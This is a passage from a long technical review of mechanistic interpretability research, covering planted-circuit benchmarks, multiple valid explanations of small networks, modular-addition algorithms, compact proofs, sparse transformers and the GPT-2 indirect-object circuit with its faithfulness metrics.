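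Researchers use this kind of faithfulness test to judge circuits in language models, and here a circuit that is supposed to be correct fails it. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many components at once can push a network into states it never normally enters. Alternatively, the components outside the circuit may have been backing each other up. The training had swapped only one of them at a time, which can miss such backup. For later networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of these components together to discourage it.

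### Whether planted circuits resemble learned ones

Gupta and colleagues compared their planted networks with ordinarily trained ones. In the example they measured, the planted network's weights were distributed much more like an ordinary network's than a compiled network's were. When they removed the parts that ACDC had rejected, accuracy also changed more like it did in ordinary networks. The planted networks are therefore more realistic than compiled ones, but networks with similar weight distributions can still be organized differently. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping each step in its own component, or for preventing the other components from affecting its output.

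Indirect object identification allows a more direct comparison between planted and learned circuits. Kevin Wang and colleagues had described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and Gupta and colleagues trained a small transformer to contain a simplified version. In the planted network, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time, and swapping one outside it almost never did. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component changed the answer an average of 2.8% of the time for those in the published circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, leaving out one early MLP block that Wang and colleagues had not studied. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These results suggest that learned circuits are much more spread out than planted ones, though the comparison exaggerates the difference because each step in the planted network had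 a whole layer.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not give faithful results on the best language models. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" but adding that some methods might rely on properties that only real networks have. Plain edge attribution patching, which did poorly on the planted networks, may be an example. It depends on gradients, and those networks had very small ones, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfection. Its poor result may therefore reflect how they planted the circuits more than how well the method works elsewhere.

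A method trained on planted circuits, such as Tan and colleagues' method, could learn to recognize signs that a circuit was planted. They limit their conclusions to networks with planted circuits and know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes the concern that results may not carry over to other networks.

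In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) attached small trainable modules to pretrained language models and taught the models a new behavior, but let the examples of that behavior change only a chosen part of each module. The circuits their search found lay mostly inside the chosen parts, far more than chance would predict. This test is closer to real conditions, because a large pretrained network surrounds the circuit. But restricting the training in this way fixes only the region where the circuit must lie, and Masiak and colleagues designed the modules to be easy to interpret.

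### Listing every explanation of a small network

All these tests assume that there is one right answer. In statistics, an answer is called identifiable if the evidence singles it out. Suppose someone fits the formula y = (p + q)x to data and finds that p + q is 5. Then p could be 1 and q 4, or the reverse, so p and q are not identifiable even though their sum is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether explanations of a network are identifiable once the behavior and the criteria for a valid explanation are fixed.

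The tests used networks that compute simple logical functions. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Explanations were searched for in two ways.

Starting from circuits, they listed the network's subgraphs and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

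One test started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. Both algorithms matched parts of the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 such matches in total.

The circuit test checks only whether a subgraph can do the job alone, so adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Two different circuits may also both be at work, in which case a complete explanation would include both. The results therefore don't show that the small network works in 45,000 different ways.

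Some of the interpretations also conflict less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues give detailed examples from a second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. With a low threshold for counting as "on", the neuron is a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1. With a high threshold, it is a NOR gate, which is on only when both are 0. They list all 24 interpretations of one of the circuits, and half use the low threshold for this neuron while half use the high one. The neuron's activity roughly tracks how many inputs are 1, and both labels discard part of that information.

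The search from algorithms finds fewer candidate explanations for this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched it, at a total of 12 locations. Two of the four amount to "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". They use the same neurons and differ only in which state of a neuron counts as 1. The other two are related in the same way, so there are two distinct algorithms and six combinations of algorithm and location.

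Even the smaller number includes accounts that disagree. In one, the first neuron of the first hidden layer computes whether at least one input is 1. In another, the third neuron does. Both accounts pass the test perfectly, so the test cannot identify where the network carries out this step.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and locations rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

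Training had more varied effects:

- Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.
- Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms, but not the number of locations for each.
- Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

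The decline with more gates is the most encouraging of these results for anyone studying language models, because a network with many tasks has less spare capacity for each. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who expects this should show why.

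### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply to their results. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, it may not matter that other explanations would pass the same tests. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

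The comparison is weaker than it looks, because no experiment distinguishes the two formulations of mechanics, whereas a researcher can test rival explanations of a network by silencing the first neuron of a layer and then the third. Explanations that predict the same result for every test so far may predict different results for the next one, as the two accounts of the one-neuron network did.

Whether a circuit is good enough therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 85 circuits can predict outputs on familiar inputs, but so can a table of inputs and outputs. Removing a behavior requires knowing which parts produce it, and the circuits differ on that. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which builds on this work, reports that its own alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

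The pragmatic reply is sound when the remaining explanations predict the same effect from a planned change. Checking this requires finding at least some of the rival explanations, and nobody can list them all except in very small networks. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation could not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself but ignores other neurons that affect the network's output would fail this requirement.

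## Small trained networks explained almost in full

Researchers cannot list every explanation of a network with hundreds of neurons, but they can study one such network until very little of it is left to explain. They have come closest with networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

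### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it had not just memorized the training pairs.

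They found that the network places the numbers on circles. Imagine a circle divided into 113 steps, and choose a whole number k, called the frequency. The number n then goes k × n steps around the circle. One of the network's frequencies is 14, and with it the sum 100 + 50 works like this:

- 14 × 100 is 1,400, which leaves 44 after division by 113, so 100 is at step 44.
- 14 × 50 is 700, which leaves 22, so 50 is at step 22.
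- Turning by 44 steps and then by 22 leads to step 66.
- 14 × 37 is 518, which leaves 66, so the number at step 66 is 37. This is the right answer, since 150 − 113 = 37.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle instead of a count of steps, and combines them with standard trigonometry. With w = 2πk/113, the calculation is:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

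cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The last line is the score for a candidate answer c. It equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, the network can store them as weights and compute the last line as a weighted sum. The first two lines are harder to compute because they multiply two values that both depend on the input.

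One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, the number 45 is at step 65, right next to 37, and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets 1.4. The strongest wrong answers, 21 and 53, get about 2.6.

### The evidence for the trigonometric algorithm

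Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that turns neuron activations into output scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was under 0.55% of the matrix's size.

The activations were consistent with the weights. Projecting the neuron activations onto those ten patterns gave approximate multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the projections. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

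When they then removed any of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's loss (its measure of error) increased sharply. Removing any other frequency did no harm. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas increased the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activity outside the ten patterns, the network did worse than guessing evenly among all 113 answers.

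This is strong evidence, since a false account would have had to pass quite different tests. However, removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores reduced the loss by 70%, so the algorithm does better than the network and isn't an exact description of it. The trigonometric algorithm explains very well why the network answers 37 rather than 45, but not why the network's loss is slightly higher than the algorithm's. The formulas for the neurons also had a gap like the one in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. They fit the neurons' activity, but they don't show how a neuron that only adds its inputs and cuts off negative values comes to compute a product.

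The account also helped researchers study how the network learned. The network had memorized its training examples after about 1,400 passes through them, but its answers on new pairs suddenly improved only around the 10,000th pass, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at different points in training and measured the resulting loss on the training examples. This loss rose steadily from about the 1,400th pass, so the network was already coming to rely on trigonometry thousands of passes before any test of its answers could have shown it.

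### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock. They trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and concluded that some of them use another algorithm, the pizza. They found it in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to give both inputs equal weight.

A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face with 12 as 0, the sums 0 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all equal 1. The midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the center, at distances of 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26 of the radius. Each answer has its own line, so the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, because some midpoints are on the opposite side of the center. Two neurons that cut off negative values can compute an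 absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. When the two inputs are opposite each other, as in 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the midpoint is the center, so it doesn't determine whether the sum is 8 or 10. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

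Zhong and colleagues use two measures to distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms. Gradient symmetricity is how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings. It should be high for a pizza but generally not for a clock, and it was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for one with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance is roughly how much of the variation in the correct answer's score remains among pairs with the same difference a − b. It should be low for a pizza, whose scores depend on that difference, and it was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

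They also reduced the embedding to one circle at a time. With only its first circle, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. This is better evidence than the two measures alone, because the formula predicts where the network will fail after an intervention.

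When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the clock algorithm. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and for transformers with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So most of the networks they trained on this very simple task had no worked-out explanation.

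### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

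When the network adds 100 and 50 modulo 113, frequency 14 hardly separates the correct answer, 37, from 29, 45 and other nearby numbers spaced 8 apart. Frequency 42 hardly separates 37 from 2, 72 and others spaced 35 apart. Each frequency leaves a set of likely candidates, and only 37 is a strong candidate in every set. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer from the rest by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number one divides by). The frequency counts they made in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all followed logarithmic curves.

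This is a more abstract description of the procedure, in Marr's sense of the word, and it can be true of the same network as the clock or pizza account. But it answers fewer questions. Someone who knew only the abstract description could not predict that one network would fail on opposite pairs when reduced to a single circle and that another would not. McCracken and colleagues don't know why networks use far fewer frequencies once they have a trainable embedding or extra layers, and they wonder whether everyone has missed something about what these networks learn.

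A second paper from largely the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), does conflict with the original account. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. If it added angles in its attention step, the inputs to its neurons should lie on a circle. For the frequency they show, they instead found a filled disc nearly identical to the pizza's. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

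If so, the neurons have to do the multiplying, and there is a simple way for them to do it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, base much of their theory on neurons that square their input. Suppose the input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is an offset, or phase, that differs between neurons. The square of this sum contains

2·cos(wa + φ)·cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a−b))

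so squaring a sum produces the product that the trigonometric identities need. In trained networks, He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights follow a wave with phase 2φ, and that the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle. If one multiplies each neuron's output by cos(wc + 2φ) and averages over all phases, most of the unwanted terms cancel, leaving

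cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. He and colleagues describe the process as a majority vote among noisy neurons. Their trained networks set negative values to zero instead of squaring every value, so the formula fits them only approximately.

The phases also matter for the dispute. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if each neuron cuts off negative values and has independent random phases for a and b, the network can add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The factor that depends on a − b averages out, and the expected score is proportional to the clock's formula, even though nothing adds the angles before the neurons act. Zhong and colleagues' two measures use only the embeddings and the output scores, so they can't distinguish this network from a real clock.

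The dispute is therefore partly about the level of description, since whether clocks and pizzas count as one algorithm depends on how much detail one wants. It is also partly about the mechanism, because whether the attention step in a given network already adds the angles is a question of fact. An interchange intervention could test this directly by copying the attention output from one pair of numbers to another pair with the same sum. On the clock face, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 have the same sum, so a clock network would have the same attention output for both, and the swap would change nothing. In a pizza network, the swap would weaken or strengthen the scores. Whatever the result, a full account would also have to explain why the two published networks scored so differently on Zhong and colleagues' measures.

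### Explanations as short proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to score explanations without relying on anyone's judgment of what counts as a good fit. The method uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a bound close to the true accuracy.

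Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each network has one attention head and no MLP block. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. For 5, 20, 60 and 61, about 77% of its attention therefore goes to 61 and most of the rest to 60.

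One can prove a network's accuracy without any explanation by running it on all 16.8 million sequences. Shorter proofs use what the researchers know about the network. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers each must also be right on more varied ones. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the proof must assume the worst possible values. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that uses the most damaging replacement.

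| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It requires only a modest understanding of the network. The third is another 16 times shorter but guarantees much less, because the explanation behind it is only approximately correct and a proof has to allow for every error.

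Small errors can add up. A hundred errors of up to 1 total 100 if they are all as large as possible and point the same way, but random ones would usually total around 10 or less. A proof can't rely on the errors being random. In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very nearly a simple pattern based on size, with a main component about 600 times larger than the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest settling for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst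 case.

They also found no short proof that the head copies correctly, and they didn't attempt networks with MLP blocks. The score also depends on how the proof is written. The proofs in the last two rows of the table differ in how cleverly they bound a sum, but the researchers' measure of how much remains unexplained is about the same for both. A low score may therefore reflect a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations obtained by any other method. It cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

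Requiring explanations to be short is still useful, because an explanation can be perfectly accurate by repeating the network. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes a transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to match brackets, as fully interpreted. McCann set four numerical tests in advance, but the specification used in them is the trained network's own weights with labels added. McCann acknowledges that three of the tests were certain to pass. The fourth compared the network's outputs with those of the ideal bracket-matching algorithm, and the mismatch was 1.74 times the allowed limit.

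### Language models trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for which they trained transformers with most weights set to zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe the resulting circuits as compact and easy to inspect, but they limit the number of active neurons instead. Their main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in each layer pass on their values at each token.

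Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", this model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues searched for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that could make this prediction alone. They measured faithfulness as the probability of "eat" with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its normal probability, so 1 is ideal. They defined completeness as the same ratio with only the circuit's neurons set to zero, so 0 is ideal. A circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.2 on completeness. It includes neurons for individual words, one for hunger, and later ones that promote "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median size of these circuits was 12.

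These circuits are small enough to read, but they explain less than their scores suggest. At most 40 neurons are active at any one token, so finding 11 that matter is less remarkable than finding 11 among 40,960. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the attention heads keep running during the tests, so the circuits do not explain how information about Jack's hunger gets to the end of the sentence. Each circuit also covers only one prompt. To check the hunger neuron's role, Korznikov and colleagues set it to −5 times its activation, which made "eat" much less likely and words such as "spin" more likely. This experiment violates the matching condition because these neurons never take negative values in normal use, so setting the neuron to zero would be a better test.

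The individual neurons are easier to describe than those in an ordinary model. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and then used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how a sparse layer's neurons might appear in an ordinary network. They trained a layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate one of the sparse layers. Most of each sparse neuron's activity ended up in about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron mixed together about 150 of the sparse ones. An ordinary layer could therefore hold the same information in a form that is much harder to read. However, a model trained normally on the same stories might not learn the same features,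 since this layer was trained to copy the sparse one.

A sparse model may not learn the same algorithm as an ordinary one. In work on modular addition, Zhong and colleagues found that changing only the strength of attention could change which algorithm a network appeared to learn, and forcing nearly all neurons to be silent is a larger change. However, *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a neuron in a model trained on a larger arithmetic task closely matches the wave pattern known from networks that only do modular addition. A circuit from a sparse model may therefore be a good hypothesis about an ordinary model, but researchers would have to test it there. For now, the sparse models are more useful for checking methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output, with the right number of features and the right number active. The vectors it learned had an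 average similarity of only 0.465 to those of the layer's actual neurons, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

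## Circuits found by intervening in language models

Ordinary language models aren't trained to be readable, so researchers look for circuits in them by intervening. They replace the output of one component after another and keep the components whose replacement changes a given behavior. The best-known result is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use its circuit as a test case. In *MechRL*, for example, Khadka (2026) used variants of the task this circuit performs to train a program that searches for circuits.

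### Two names and 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

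It matters how one states this phenomenon. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model is only about 80% accurate on the task, probably because the paper counts an answer as right only when the model ranks the correct name above every other word. Wang and colleagues set out to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", not why it gives a name at all.

A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To see whether the model works this way, Wang and colleagues started at the output and traced the influences backward with path patching, which tests whether one head directly affects a chosen target. The target can be the final scores or the query, key or value of a later head.

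1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again, but give the head its output from the three-name version and hold every other head at its original output. The change can now reach the target only directly or through MLP blocks.
3. Record what the target receives.
4. Run the original a last time, give the target what it received in step 3, and let everything after it run normally.

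If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, the path matters. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads this way and sorted them by what they do:

- Three name mover heads act at the last position. They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") steer the name movers away from "John".
- Three duplicate token heads and four induction heads act at the second "John" and register that the name has come up before. The induction heads rely on two previous token heads, which mark each position with the token before it.
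- Two negative name mover heads push down the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from being confidently wrong.
- Eight backup name mover heads take over when the name movers are missing.

More than one kind of evidence supports the labels. The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. When Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a name, that name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

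Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction from this account. If the model finds "John" by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The error rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

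### Ablation, patching and recording as matched experiments

The three experiments on the worm have close counterparts here, and Wang and colleagues carried out all three on the S-inhibition heads.

Ablation corresponds to inhibition. Replacing the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with averages reduces the isolated circuit's preference for "Mary" from 3.10 to 0.24, so the circuit needs those heads.

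Activation patching corresponds to stimulation. Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink to John and inserted them into the original run. The input sentence was unchanged, but the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" went from 3.55 to −3.16, so it now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

Recordings of normal runs show that, at the last position, the S-inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John", as expected if they pick up the information that the name is a repeat.

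Patching can also show what a head communicates, which stimulating a neuron rarely does. By mixing outputs from different sentences, Wang and colleagues separated two signals, one for where the first "John" stands and one for which name to avoid. The results roughly fit

preference = 2.31·P + 0.99·T

where P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name, and T is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other one and 0 for an unrelated one. So the heads mostly pass on a location. That goes well beyond the bare claim that they matter.

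These experiments only partly satisfy the matching condition, which requires induced activity to resemble natural activity. Each patched output comes from a real sentence, but when P is −1 and T is 1, the heads' outputs indicate Mary's position and John's name, a combination no ordinary sentence would produce. Averaged outputs can also be unnatural. A name mover writes one name at a time, so its average output over many sentences is a blend of names that it may never write. Replacing a single head's output with such a blend probably does little harm, but to score a whole circuit, researchers replace most of the network at once, and the departures from normal activity can add up.

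### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three scores for a whole circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average preference for the right name. To run a circuit, they replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without a set of heads K.

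faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for K = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

minimality of v = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so people usually describe the circuit as recovering 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness alone cannot show that a circuit is complete. Suppose a model contains two separate copies of a circuit and gives the right answer if either one works. Someone who found only the first copy would measure perfect faithfulness. The completeness test would reveal the mistake, because when K is the whole first copy, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit while the model still works. A circuit is therefore complete only if the incompleteness score is small for every K.

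Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Random subsets gave small scores, and so did removing one class of heads at a time. Wang and colleagues then used a program to build K step by step, making the score as large as possible. The circuit failed this test, because the program found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original preference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

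Judged by faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit would be preferred to the full one, which scored 87%. The smaller circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, although it is half the size and leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and several others. Tests with random subsets showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the two did about equally badly under the program's search.

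The minimality score measures how much each head v matters after some other set of heads K is removed. For example, without two of the duplicate token heads, the circuit's preference is 1.90, and removing the third, head 0.1, lowers it to 0.60. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low enough that the weakest backup heads passed with a difference of 0.04, about 1% of the original preference.

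All of these tests left the MLP blocks running. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP block after the first, the model preferred the wrong name, with a score of −1.1. These blocks may contribute to the choice between the names, or removing them all may break the model. Either way, the circuit describes how information moves between positions, but not everything that happens to that information.

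### Backup heads and the second kidney

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, far less than expected. Other heads had begun to copy that name. Part of the recovery also came from the negative heads, which reduced the preference less than before, and one of them even began to increase it.

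Self-repair is the tendency of other components to compensate for one that a researcher has ablated. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero and so favors networks with backup components. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without it, typically restored about 70% of what an ablation had removed.

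Ordinary ablation measures what the network loses after the rest of it has adjusted, so someone who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching avoids this error by holding the other heads at their original outputs, which allows it to measure what a head contributes in the intact network.

The comparison with kidneys is inexact because both kidneys filter blood all the time, whereas most backup heads do little until the name movers are removed. Whether the backup heads belong to the mechanism depends on which account of relevance one accepts. On Craver and colleagues' account, a part must help carry the input's influence to the output, which a nearly idle head does not do. On Couch's account, a part is relevant if some sufficient set needs it, as sets without the name movers need the backup heads. Most of this disagreement disappears when the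 phenomenon is stated more exactly. The backup heads contribute little to the intact model's preference for "Mary", but they are a large part of why that preference survives the removal of the name movers.

Combined ablations revealed the backup heads only because Wang and colleagues already knew which heads to disable first. A search without that knowledge would have to consider 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three among the 144 heads, and here the backups appeared only after three particular heads were disabled. Combined ablations also don't show whether a backup was already active in the intact network. The more heads one disables, the less the remaining activity resembles activity in normal use, so a head's new role may be a result of the damage.

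### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on seemingly minor choices about how the circuit is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the indirect object circuit fixed and varied the testing method.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads, which changes what every later component receives. Replacing a connection changes the input to only one component. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections, the scores rose substantially, and when they also used the token positions specified in the circuit, the median was well over 100%. This test is the closest match to the circuit as described, so the claimed connections alone typically produce a stronger preference than the full model does. Scores were lower when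 replacement values came from individual sentences instead of averages, and when ablation covered every token position.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order produces much higher scores for their circuit. (It also reveals how widely the score varies from prompt to prompt.)

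Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only if the ablation method is also specified. They demonstrate this on the compiled network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One connection carries each token's position to an attention head. Resampling this connection, which means replacing its value with the value from another input of the same length, changes nothing because the positions are identical, so the connection seems irrelevant. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, and the network fails. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and faulted three search methods that used resampled values, or approximations to them, for missing it. When Miller and colleagues had all three methods test connections and scored them against the circuit that resampling requires, each method recovered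 that circuit perfectly.

The connection is a standing condition, meaning that it does not vary across inputs, so resampling cannot detect it but setting it to zero can. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include whatever tells the model to output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that for granted. In Craver and Kaplan's terms, the replacement value sets the contrast to be explained. With zero ablation, the contrast is between "Mary" and some other kind of word, and with mean ablation it is between "Mary" and "John".

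That defense covers only some of the variation, because some choices change the score without changing the question. The order in which one averages percentages does not correspond to any contrast, and if a circuit consists of connections, testing whole heads tests a different claim from the one made about the circuit.

### Testing circuits against strict hypotheses

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what a perfect circuit or a random one would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

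- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model should do no better on inputs that the full model finds easy than on inputs it finds hard.
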